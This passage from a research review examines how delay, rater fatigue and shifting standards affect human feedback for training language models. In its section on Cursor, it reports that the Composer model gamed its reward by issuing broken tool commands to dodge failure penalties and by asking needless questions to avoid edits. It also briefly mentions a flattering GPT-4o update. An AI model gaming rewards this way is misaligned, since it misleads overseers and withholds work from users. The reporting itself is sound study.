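| Score to train against | The newest reward model's; the average or lowest score from all reward models so far; the score from a model with their averaged weights |
| Starting point for the policy | The original policy; the last round's policy; a blend of the two |

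When trained only on the newest comparisons, the fourth reward model had as much data as the first and differed mainly in the age of the answers, but it did substantially better. Policies trained against the first reward model collapsed once they had moved far enough from the original policy, with the judge's scores falling below zero, while policies from the later rounds stayed above zero at the same distance. This is probably the most direct evidence that fresh comparisons help apart from adding more data. Old comparisons were still useful, since a same-sized sample from all rounds did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, and pooling everything did best.

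Combining reward models worked less well than pooling the comparisons. With the smaller reward models, averaging their scores or weights was not clearly better than using the newest one. With the larger ones, training on the average or the lowest score came close to the pooled result by the fourth round. The policy's starting point mattered more. Policies that continued directly from the last round scored no better than zero on average in rounds three and four, after overoptimising earlier. Blending the old and new policies improved scores steadily, but they stayed below those of policies that started afresh.

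The simulated judge applies the same standard in every round, doesn't get tired and gives its verdicts immediately. People find pairs from later rounds harder to tell apart, and a laboratory that hurries them may get worse choices. Wolf and colleagues therefore measured the benefit of fresh comparisons whose quality doesn't depend on how they were collected, and some of that benefit could disappear when people make the comparisons.

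Asghari and colleagues report a far larger gain, also with simulated raters. Their online method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. They extrapolate that this tenfold advantage would grow to a thousandfold at a million choices. Besides using fresh feedback, the method estimated how uncertain the reward model was and used that to choose which answers to compare, so the tenfold figure doesn't measure what a laboratory would gain from a faster vendor alone.

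### How much delay the training algorithm tolerates

Staleness also arises in policy training, even without raters. The policy generates a batch of answers and the reward model scores them, but the policy may have changed by the time the training algorithm uses them. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that this happens both during generation and while finished answers are queued for training. Some systems combine text from different versions of the policy in one answer.

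Engineers accept training on slightly old answers because it saves time. In an asynchronous system, some processors generate new answers while others train on earlier ones, so neither group has to wait. According to Lambert, such systems are built on the assumption that nearly fresh answers are good enough for stable learning.

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, tested how far this holds. They trained summarisers for 256 steps, with 512 answers per step, and had the policy write the answers for between 1 and 64 steps at a time. At 64, it produced new answers only four times in the run. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Ziegler's and Bai's teams used, did about equally well with answers for one or two steps and then declined. Stale answers slowed its progress but didn't change how much quality it gained for a given distance from the original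 policy. An online version of DPO, which learns from pairs of recent answers ranked by the reward model, tolerated stale answers much better and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at 64.

Training on older answers hurt larger policies less, but using a larger reward model did not help. Noukhovitch and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on answers that were one step old. GPT-4o judged its answers better than human-written ones 57.2% of the time, the same rate as for a version trained on fresh answers, and training took 38% less time.

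They also tried to use the computing time lost when answers or scores arrive slowly, as scores can when people give them. Taking two or three training steps on the same batch gave their smaller policies better results for a given number of answers. But the policies moved further from their starting point to reach the same quality, which would make an ageing reward model even less reliable.

Longer intervals can work too. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model writing the answers received the latest training. They started from a model that solved 47.4% of problems in Math500, a mathematics test, and trained it with DPO:

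| Model writing the answers updated | Math500 problems solved |
|---|---|
| Never (offline) | 53.7% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% |
| Every step (online) | 58.7% |

The differences among the last three rows are about the size of the measurement error, but offline training is clearly worse. On open-ended requests scored by a reward model, updating every 5 or 10 steps was again about as good as updating at every step. Training on these requests with updates every 100 steps was too unstable at the settings used. Fully online training raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chat answers, by 56.6% relative to offline training.

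Some other training algorithms have a separate problem with old answers. They weight each answer by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. An answer that has become 100 times as likely gets a weight of 100. The effective sample size, which measures how many equally weighted answers a batch is worth, is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

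If 99 answers in a batch of 100 have a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 199² / 10,099, or about 4, and that one answer largely determines what the policy learns from the batch. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicted noisier policy updates. By making the training steps smaller whenever it fell, among other changes, they kept training stable on mathematics and general reasoning with answers up to 128 steps old.

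These experiments can easily make slow human feedback look safer than it is, because their reward models and answer-checking programs stayed fixed and could score any new answer immediately. The mark on an old answer to a sum stays correct however much the policy has changed. When human comparisons go stale, the scores become unreliable, and no weighting of the answers can fix a wrong score. The results support some delay between writing an answer and training on it, but give little evidence of how long a reward model can go without new human judgements.

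### Loops measured in hours

The fastest documented loops get feedback from customers instead of raters. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains the model on programmers' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

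In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user will accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training favours showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The method needs users' decisions about the current model's suggestions, which is why new versions are released so often. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit came from interrupting people less.

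Cursor can move this quickly because users give feedback as they work, with no vendor, queue or separate rating task. But quick feedback can be inaccurate. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of such a loop that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if they were still thinking or had stopped to answer the phone.

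Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release an improved version every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens from user sessions into rewards, updates the model, and runs automated tests before release. In a live comparison between versions, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues say older data would make training harder and increase the risk of overoptimisation.

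Fast turnaround did not prevent Cursor's model, Composer, from exploiting errors in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user unnecessary questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

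Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work in live use, because people trying to finish their work are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. That holds only to the extent that the reward reflects their dissatisfaction, and in both of these cases it didn't. Rewarding user approval can also reinforce the wrong behaviour, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering.

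Five hours is enough for automated tests but leaves people little time to study how a model's behavior is changing. Small shifts can pass the tests at each release and still add up over dozens of releases. Cursor also lacks the pause for checking data that batched collection allows, so it has to rely more on noticing problems after release, though it can then correct the model within hours.

Cursor expects user feedback on Composer to slow down. Users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit, but as coding agents take on longer tasks, people may check on them only every few hours or less often. Their feedback will then be about finished work instead of single edits, and releasing new versions faster won't make it arrive sooner.

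## Fatigue and practice within a working session

A rater may judge the fiftieth comparison of the day differently from the first for reasons unrelated to the answers. The rater may be tired, more practiced, trying to get paid for as little effort as possible, or influenced by the previous item, and these causes can have similar effects on the data. The evidence for an effect of tiredness is mixed, and very little of it comes from people comparing chatbot answers.

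### Four effects that look alike

Tiredness is a temporary loss of attention that rest should repair. Satisficing, a term from survey research, means settling for a good enough answer instead of weighing all the options. A satisficing rater may not be tired but does only what it takes to get paid. Practice makes people faster and often more accurate, and most of the gain should remain after a night's sleep. Contrast shifts the judgement of an item away from that of the previous one, so an ordinary answer looks poor after an excellent one.

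| Effect | Speed | Agreement between raters | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Slower or more erratic, unless the rater starts taking shortcuts | Falls, then recovers after rest | Scattered, or towards whatever is easiest to notice |
| Satisficing | Faster | Falls if raters take different shortcuts, but can rise if they share one | Towards the choice that takes least effort, such as a default label |
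| Practice | Faster, with most of the gain early on | Usually rises | Errors become rarer |
| Contrast | Little change | Falls if raters see the items in different orders | Away from the previous item |

Raters may speed up late in a session because they have had practice or because they are satisficing, which means putting in only enough effort to give an acceptable answer. Falling agreement could come from tiredness, satisficing or contrast with earlier items, but not from practice. Tired raters may also begin to satisfice. A break helps distinguish tiredness from practice, because it should undo only the tiredness. Showing each rater the items in a different random order makes contrast effects average out.

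Comparing answers gives some protection against contrast effects. If an excellent pair makes both answers in the next pair look worse, the rater may still pick the same one. But many projects also ask how much better the chosen answer is. A shift in those ratings matters when a laboratory uses them to discard close pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3.

### Judgements that move within 50 items

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, looked for changes within one short task. They randomly divided 3,000 tweets into batches of 50 and shuffled each batch. Each of 908 raters labelled one batch, deciding whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. About 15 raters labelled each batch, three for each of five screen layouts.

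Raters were less likely to mark a tweet as hateful or offensive the later it came. They were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Overall, they marked about 30% of tweets as hateful and 56% as offensive, so the shift is small but not trivial.

Beck and colleagues suggest tiredness or boredom as the cause, because the differences between layouts did not fit an explanation based on contrast. Their design can't establish this, because everyone who rated a batch saw it in the same order. If the tweets in the last positions happened to be slightly milder, all 15 raters' labels would reflect that. The published standard errors are also about the size they would be if all 44,550 labels were treated as independent, although the labels cover only 3,000 tweets. The result is therefore less certain than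 its p-values (below 0.001) suggest.

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports the full experiment behind these data, which includes a cleaner comparison. In two of the layouts, raters answered one question for all 50 tweets and then the other question for the same 50. Raters who started with the offensive-language question said yes for 59.0% of tweets, while those who reached it in the second half said yes for 54.4%. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% in the first half and 31.8% in the second. Milder tweets in the second half can't explain these gaps, because the tweets were identical and raters were assigned to layouts at random. But by the second half, raters had already read every tweet once, which may have dulled the tweets' impact even if the raters weren't tired.

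Carelessness may also make people more lenient. In the harmfulness ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower, out of 100, than the more consistent half. This compares different people, so it doesn't show that anyone becomes more lenient over a session.

### Accuracy that holds for months

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) found almost no decline in performance among people on Mechanical Turk who described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other people's questions and answers. They had expected a decline because earlier research had linked repetitive work to slower reactions and poor decisions. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks, which took between five and seven hours.

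| Task | Period | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 9 months | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 3 months | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 3 months | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

A description or answer counted as accurate if most of the workers who checked it said it was, and a check counted as accurate if it matched the majority. The busiest 1% of people describing images each worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

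Workers' accuracy was steady enough to predict from their first few tasks. Among question writers with at least 200 tasks, each worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy in the final tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Predicting the group average for everyone gave an error of 6.9 points.

Hata and colleagues then tested whether people were doing only enough to reach the pass mark. They gave 1,134 new workers a checking task with a pass mark of either 70% or 96%, and showed some of them their current score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups. The higher pass mark mostly affected who kept working. Of the 267 people who had to meet it and could see their score, 200 stopped after falling below 96%.

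Some satisficing didn't show up in the accuracy figures. About 7% of the people describing images and 2% of those writing questions came to rely on stock phrases that suited almost any picture. The phrases were true, so they counted as correct. A rater comparing chatbot answers could similarly always pick the longer one, and a check on obvious cases might never catch it.

### How both findings can hold

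Beck and colleagues measured how often raters said yes, while Hata and colleagues measured how often raters were right. A photograph either shows a dog catching a frisbee or it doesn't, and a tired person can usually still tell. Whether a tweet is hateful depends partly on the rater's standard, which can change without anyone making a clear mistake. Some comparisons of chatbot answers resemble the image tasks, for example when one answer contains a plain factual error. Choosing between two good answers is more like judging tweets, and later training rounds contain more such choices.

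The workers in Hata's study could also stop whenever they liked. Someone who quits when tired produces few labels while tired, whereas a rater with a quota or a fixed shift may have to keep working. The 100-task minimum excluded about three quarters of the people who described images, including anyone who lost patience in the first few hours. Even the workers who met the minimum may have stopped just before their work would have got worse.

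The two studies also cover different timescales. Hata and colleagues located each task by the share of the worker's total tasks completed so far. The halfway point therefore mixes workers who had just started a session with workers finishing a long one, so a decline that occurred each day and was reversed by sleep would hardly show. Beck's raters worked through a single batch. Neither study followed people through a whole working day, which is the period that matters most to a laboratory deciding how long a shift should be.

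Together, the studies suggest that a steep long-term decline in simple tasks is unlikely, but they don't rule out smaller shifts in judgement within a session. Testing new raters on a few items can identify careful people, but it doesn't show whether their choices in the fifth hour will match those in the first.

### What practice changes

Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, summarise earlier studies in which labelling times fell quickly and then levelled off, while labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. For their own analysis, they split each person's work into an early and a late phase and excluded anything after that to avoid fatigue effects. This is sensible for studying practice, but researchers who use this design will find improvement and miss any later decline.

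Practice doesn't always increase agreement among raters. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) followed people who marked attempts at social influence in texts. Their average time fell from 6.56 minutes per text in the first round to 5.86 in a repeat round. Experts' agreement rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among non-experts stayed at about 0.29.

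Annotators can also get faster while their work becomes more mechanical. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports on three people who labelled the sentiment of tweets over successive batches. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 by the sixth. All three gave increasingly long runs of the same label, and they disagreed more often over whether a tweet was negative or neutral. This looks more like satisficing than practice, although a change in the tweets could also have lengthened the runs. The time between labels was almost the same whether or not the raters agreed on a tweet, so filtering out fast labels would not have identified the bad ones.

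Research on summaries comes closer to preference ranking. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) worked with six trained raters who received a daily wage regardless of how many items they finished. After six months of choosing the best of five summaries, the raters switched to a new interface in which they ranked as many of the top summaries as they wished. Average chance-corrected agreement was 0.59 with the old interface. With the new one it was 0.46, though it rose to 0.52 by the last 100 items. The new task was also harder, so unfamiliarity probably explains only part of the initial drop.

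If this pattern is general, a laboratory that changes its interface or instructions between rounds will get noisier comparisons at the start of the next round. In a weekly loop, raters may spend much of the week relearning the job. Researchers who compare the first days of one round with the last days of the previous one could then mistake the raters' lost practice for a change in the model.

### Distressing material

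Some preference work, such as Anthropic's red-teaming task, involves reading unpleasant material, but most evidence of how such material affects workers comes from related labelling jobs.

Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, interviewed nine Mechanical Turk workers about labelling misogynistic tweets. One said their choice could depend on their mood or on something they had read that day. If they were annoyed at how sensitive the world had become, they might decide that a borderline tweet wasn't hate speech. Another said they had to leave the computer every 30 minutes or so when labelling hate speech, though they could keep going on other tasks, and that they found the work exhausting even with emotional detachment. These are self-reports, and Hettiachchi and colleagues did not measure whether workers' labels differed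 before and after a break.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways in which raters' distress could affect preference data. A vendor might move people between screening harmful content and ranking chatbot answers, and the effect would then depend on their recent assignments. Or the prompts in the ranking task might concern abuse or self-harm, and the effect would build up during a session. They predict that strained raters will favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional sympathy over answers that move on to practical help. If they are right, a model trained on those choices would learn to comfort people in distress at the expense of directing them to help. Only someone with access to individual raters' histories could test that prediction properly.

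### Breaks and variety

Shorter sessions, regular breaks and a mix of tasks are the obvious remedies for fatigue, but no published trial appears to have tested any of them on comparisons of chatbot answers. The workers Hata and colleagues studied chose their own breaks, so their steady accuracy doesn't show what a fixed schedule would do. The paper also cites research in which people misjudged how much rest they needed and returned to work before they had recovered. That is a reason to schedule breaks instead of leaving them to raters, but it doesn't show how long the breaks should be.

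*Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) describes an attempt to relieve monotony by telling some workers that their task, marking the centres of cells in images, served a meaningful purpose. This raised the share of cells marked within two pixels of the true centre by 3.9% in the United States, a result on the edge of statistical significance, and made no difference in India. As Hata and colleagues point out, the participants did the task only a few times, so the experiment can't show whether a sense of purpose helps hours into a shift.

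### Direct evidence from comparisons of model answers

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) gives a rare direct figure for fatigue in preference work. Five raters made either-or choices, five used a five-point scale, and five used sliders that let them express uncertainty. Du reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour with either-or choices, 0.06 with the scale and 0.03 with the sliders. Either-or choices took an average of 45.2 seconds each.

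These numbers are weak evidence. Du doesn't define the quality measure, and with five people in each group, a couple of unusually patient raters could account for the whole difference. Each rater had about 3,000 pairs to judge, which takes roughly 38 hours at 45 seconds each. If quality is scored from 0 to 1, a steady loss of 0.08 per hour would take it from 1 to 0 in less than 13 hours, so either quality recovered between sessions or the figure means something else.

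In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of longer texts, seven students compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories over seven days. An earlier version of the paper gives an overall median of 5.2 minutes per pair, with individual medians between 108 and 418 seconds. Reading two 450-word stories in 108 seconds requires a pace of 500 words a minute and leaves no time for the six judgements required on each pair. The researchers found no sign of rushing in the fastest rater and kept that person's data, partly because the pace stayed even throughout. The even pace rules out speeding up late in the work, but the rater may have skimmed from the start. Agreement among the students was barely above chance, so tiredness could not have lowered it much.

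de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people read before they choose. They blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and 300 raters uncovered it by moving the mouse. Raters went back to something they had already read in 54% of cases, and rereading went with higher agreement. Long reading times went with lower agreement, probably because close pairs take longer to decide. Raters were also more likely to skip the later parts of an answer.

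Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people judging chatbot answers for *OASST-ETC Dataset*. Each person judged only ten pairs, which is too few to show much about fatigue, but raters skimmed the ends of answers even in this short session. If they skim more as the hours pass, they will reject fewer long answers for mistakes near the end, and the reward model will be trained less strongly to penalise those mistakes. Laboratories could test this by recording eye movements in longer sessions.

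Response time is a poor substitute for such measurements. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), hired raters took 150 seconds on average to judge model answers. Large disagreements often involved judgements that were very brief or lasted more than 1,000 seconds. A very long time may mean that the rater's mind wandered or that they took a break.

### What a log of time on task would need

Public preference data rarely include the information needed to test for fatigue. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, timestamps are often available, but reliable codes for individual raters are less common, and records of breaks, workload and earlier material are usually missing. Timestamps alone can mislead when raters take breaks. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a study of machine translation, raters took breaks lasting from a few minutes to several hours, which made it difficult to measure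 how long the work itself took.

| What to record | What it would help to separate |
|---|---|
| An anonymous, stable code for each rater | Changes within a person from differences between people |
| When the pair appeared, when the rater chose, and how long the window was active | Slow reading from absence |
| Breaks and total hours worked that day, including other projects | Tiredness from practice |
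| The preceding pairs, and whether any were distressing | Contrast and distress from tiredness |
| The position and length of each answer, and any change of choice | Careful decisions from shortcuts |
| The version of the policy and of the instructions | Harder pairs or new rules from tired raters |
| When and why the rater stopped | Steady work from the departure of people who were struggling |

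The log would also need some pairs that the same rater judges twice, because people are inconsistent even when rested. Ghafouri and colleagues found one rater who scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

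A modest effect of tiredness would be hard to see against that much noise. A laboratory would need roughly 1,400 repeated comparisons from early in sessions and another 1,400 from late in them to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in consistency from 68% to 63%. That is a small number for a company that collects tens of thousands of comparisons a week. The company could also assign session lengths and breaks at random, so that the late comparisons don't come mainly from raters who tire least.

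## How raters' standards shift from round to round

Drift is a lasting change between rounds in how people judge the same answers, unlike tiredness, which goes away with rest. Laboratories usually pool comparisons from every round, so drift can leave the reward model with a mix of old and new standards that no rater may ever have held.

Raters' standards can drift because they get used to better answers and expect more, or because the laboratory rewrites the instructions. More comparisons also become nearly tied as the policy improves and its answers get closer in quality, which looks like drift in the data even when standards haven't changed. All three changes can build up over the same project, so telling them apart takes some care.

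### Ratings that moved with the policy

The most direct report of drift in preference work is a remark in an appendix by Ziegler and colleagues, who at first had raters score answers from 1 to 10. The scores tended to drift during training because raters adjusted to what the changing policy was writing. The team gave no figures for the drift, and it was only one of their reasons for switching to comparisons. Two good raters often used the scale differently, and when most scores were 7s and 8s, a careless rater could get past the quality filter with a simple strategy.

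Shifting standards can hide progress. If raters come to use a 6 to mean "about as good as usual", a typical answer in the fifth week gets the same score as a typical answer in the first, even if it is much better. A reward model trained on both weeks learns that the two answers are equally good, so the policy gets no extra reward for improving.

Comparisons avoid this particular problem. Let c(t) stand for how generous a rater feels at time t, and add it to the rater's impression of each answer. When the rater compares the two answers, it cancels:

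(r(A) + c(t)) − (r(B) + c(t)) = r(A) − r(B)

A shift in a rater's standards cancels out of a comparison between two answers only if it affects both equally. Suppose a rater scores an answer as its accuracy plus w times its warmth. Answer A has 3 points for accuracy and 1 for warmth, and answer B has 2 and 3. When w is 0.3, A leads by 3.3 to 2.9. When w is 0.7, B leads by 4.1 to 3.7. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that the rater picks A falls from 60% to 40%. A better model could plausibly cause such a shift, because raters may pay more attention to warmth once nearly every answer is accurate.

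Raters' changed expectations may also have affected comparisons. In one test, raters put some of Bai and colleagues' models closer together than before, as measured in Elo points. A 100-point lead on this scale means winning 64% of the time, and a 50-point lead means winning 57%. The raters had mostly been chatting with stronger models before the test, and two weak answers may look equally bad to someone used to better ones. The result is weak evidence that standards shifted, though, because the pool of raters had also changed and the researchers favoured another explanation.

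### More near-ties

Over the weekly batches collected for *Llama 2*, near-ties became more common and raters marked a smaller share of pairs "significantly better". Meta called the rise in near-ties dramatic but published it only as a chart, without percentages.

Better models may not be the whole explanation, because the task also changed. The average answer grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last, and the average conversation from 547 tokens to 1,008. The prompts got harder too, judging by the reward scores of the answers Meta's models gave to each batch. Harder prompts might have produced more ties if both answers failed, or fewer if the prompts exposed differences between the models.

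The strength labels can themselves drift, because each is a rating on an absolute scale. A rater who hasn't seen a large difference for weeks may start calling moderate ones "significantly better", and the chart would then understate how similar the answers had become. A rater who has grown more demanding may do the opposite.

Such a shift can affect training even if every choice stays the same. Meta used the strength labels in the loss, the quantity that reward-model training tries to minimise:

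loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Here σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability in the Bradley–Terry formula, and m is a margin that depends on the label. In one version that Meta tested, m was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for a near-tie. If the reward model already scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, training pushes to widen the gap about 23% more strongly when the label is "better" than when it is "slightly better". The practical effect is probably small, since these margins raised accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test only from 62.5% to 63.0%.

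Near-ties are also the simplest explanation for why Anthropic's final reward model predicted raters' choices less accurately for later policies. Bai and colleagues measured its accuracy at 74% on the starting model's replies, 70% on replies picked by rejection sampling, and 67% on replies from the weekly online loop. All three figures come from the same reward model, so they don't show that reward models got worse from round to round.

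Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters choose the higher-scoring answer 74% of the time when the two scores differ by 1.05 points, and 67% when they differ by 0.71. A modest narrowing of the typical gap would therefore produce this whole decline, even if no rater's standard had changed.

Raters' standards could still have drifted. Less than a fifth of the helpfulness comparisons came from the online loop, so the reward model learned mostly from earlier judgements and would have predicted later ones less well if standards had changed. Anthropic could check this by comparing the reward model's accuracy on pairs from each stage that have the same gap in reward-model score. If accuracy was equal, the overall decline would be explained by later answers being closer in quality. If accuracy was still lower on the later pairs, raters' standards could have drifted, or the reward model could have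 seen too few answers of that quality.

### When a laboratory discards weak preferences

When Meta trained Llama 3, it discarded pairs of responses that raters judged to be close, and Anthropic discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences. A rule like this removes a larger share of the data as near-ties become more common.

Suppose a laboratory collects 10,000 comparisons in each of six rounds and discards the weak preferences, whose share rises steadily from 30% to 60%. It keeps 7,000 comparisons from the first round but only 4,000 from the last. The first round then makes up 21% of the pooled data and the last round 12%, instead of 17% each. This biases the reward model towards the oldest answers and standards. Batches that grow over the project, as Meta's did for Llama 2, can offset this.

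The late comparisons that survive are also unusual, because when both answers are normally good, a strong preference often means that one of them failed. These pairs therefore mainly train the reward model to recognise failures.

Under the rule, the data also change when raters use the scale differently. If raters start saying "better" where they used to say "slightly better", more of their comparisons pass the filter, even though they still prefer the same answers. A laboratory could avoid the imbalance between rounds by keeping the same share of comparisons from each round, but it would have to accept weaker preferences in the later ones.

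### Rewritten instructions

OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they compared answers for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluations. In those evaluations, raters could still prefer an answer that was slightly less truthful or harmless if it was much more helpful and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice.

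Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller is safe. One answer is thorough but contains a small error, and the other is correct but leaves out half of what the user needs. A rater following the training instructions would probably pick the first answer, and the same rater following the evaluation instructions would pick the second. OpenAI used the new priorities only for evaluation, so it didn't train the reward model on both sets of priorities, but it judged the finished model by a standard that had been secondary during training.

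When revisions to the instructions are smaller, labels made under different versions are more likely to end up mixed together in the training data. OpenAI changed its instructions during the project when they proved confusing or inconsistent. It also stopped asking raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, because they had to guess too much about how people would use it.

By contrast, Anthropic largely let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. This avoids sudden changes caused by new wording, but nothing keeps the raters' standards from drifting. When Bai and colleagues tried asking people to provoke harmful replies and then pick the *less* harmful one, some found the combination confusing and made mistakes. So a new instruction can add errors as well as change the standard.

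New instructions are the easiest cause of drift to study because the date of the change is known. For a week or two after a revision, a laboratory can randomly assign raters to the old or new version and have both groups judge the same pairs of responses. The difference between the groups' judgments is the effect of the new wording.

### When harmful answers become rare

People tend to widen a category when examples of it become scarce. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari et al., 2018), participants judged whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue. When the experimenters made blue dots rarer, participants began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened when people looked for threatening faces or unethical research proposals. With the dots, the shift occurred even when the experimenters warned participants about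 it and paid them to resist it.

As models get safer, harm labels could shift in the same way. Meta's raters marked each answer in the Llama 2 safety task as safe or unsafe. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and only the preferred answer was safe in the remaining 18%. If unsafe answers became much rarer, raters might start to mark milder answers as unsafe. *Llama 2* reports that adding a training term based on these labels raised the share of unsafe answers that the reward model caught from 73% to 90%. If raters began to label more kinds of answers unsafe, the same term would teach the reward model to penalise answers that earlier raters had accepted, and the policy would probably refuse more requests.

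No published study appears to have tested this on model answers, and it may not apply to them. Red-teaming raters try to provoke harmful answers, so they may keep seeing plenty of them. Within a single session, Beck and colleagues found the opposite order effect, with raters becoming more lenient.

Comparisons offer some protection against shifting standards, because a rater can pick the less harmful of two answers without deciding where harm begins. The protection is weaker when the rater must choose between a useful but risky answer and a cautious refusal. The choice may then depend on whether the rater considers the risky answer too harmful, and that standard shifts from round to round.

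Research on exam marking shows that training and written criteria don't fully prevent drift. In *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, published in 2000, Peter Congdon and Joy McQueen studied trained raters who marked pupils' writing over seven days. When the raters marked the first day's work again at the end, ten of them were significantly harsher or more lenient than they had been a week earlier. They marked on a scale, which is closer to OpenAI's abandoned 1-to-10 ratings than to comparisons.

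### How often people change their minds anyway

People give different answers to the same question even when their standards haven't shifted. A laboratory needs to know how often this happens before it can recognise drift. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, argue that researchers should report how well raters agree with themselves over time, as well as with one another.

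In the available figures, raters' agreement with their own earlier labels is low. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, agreement with labels from before the project averaged 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.32 between different people. Experts' agreement with themselves was 0.51, and non-experts' was 0.39. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since raters who learn during a project should correct a few of their early labels.

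*Temporal and second language influence on intra-annotator agreement and stability* (2023) reports that people labelling hate speech also agreed with themselves significantly less than researchers usually assume. Switching between English and German did not make them less consistent, although the researchers had expected it to. For comparisons of chatbot answers, the closest figure is the 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where ten raters judged the same pairs three days apart.

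Some of this inconsistency is systematic. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function in the story, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The labels changed in a pattern, with both readings going through much the same functions but starting them one step apart. One reader and three myths can't show how common this is, but a rater comparing chatbot answers might likewise apply a familiar rule a little earlier or later than before.

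Agreement between raters is a poor substitute for repeated labels. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, agreement among the three raters fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, after their speed had levelled off. Their standards may have diverged, or the tweets may have become harder. Adding a new rater can also lower agreement. In the project described in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement on whether posts stigmatised mental illness fell from 62% to 39% when a new rater joined. If all the raters become stricter together, agreement may not fall at all.

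*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) proposes repeating a labelling task at intervals and correlating the combined results from each repetition. This can reveal changes that measuring agreement within each repetition would miss. But correlation does not detect a uniform shift in scores. If every harm score rises by ten points between two repetitions, the correlation is still perfect, so a laboratory should compare the averages too.

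### What the 18.6% figure measures

When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent raters, 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped. The ratings came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful). The raters judged people's requests, not a model's answers, and nobody rated an identical prompt twice.

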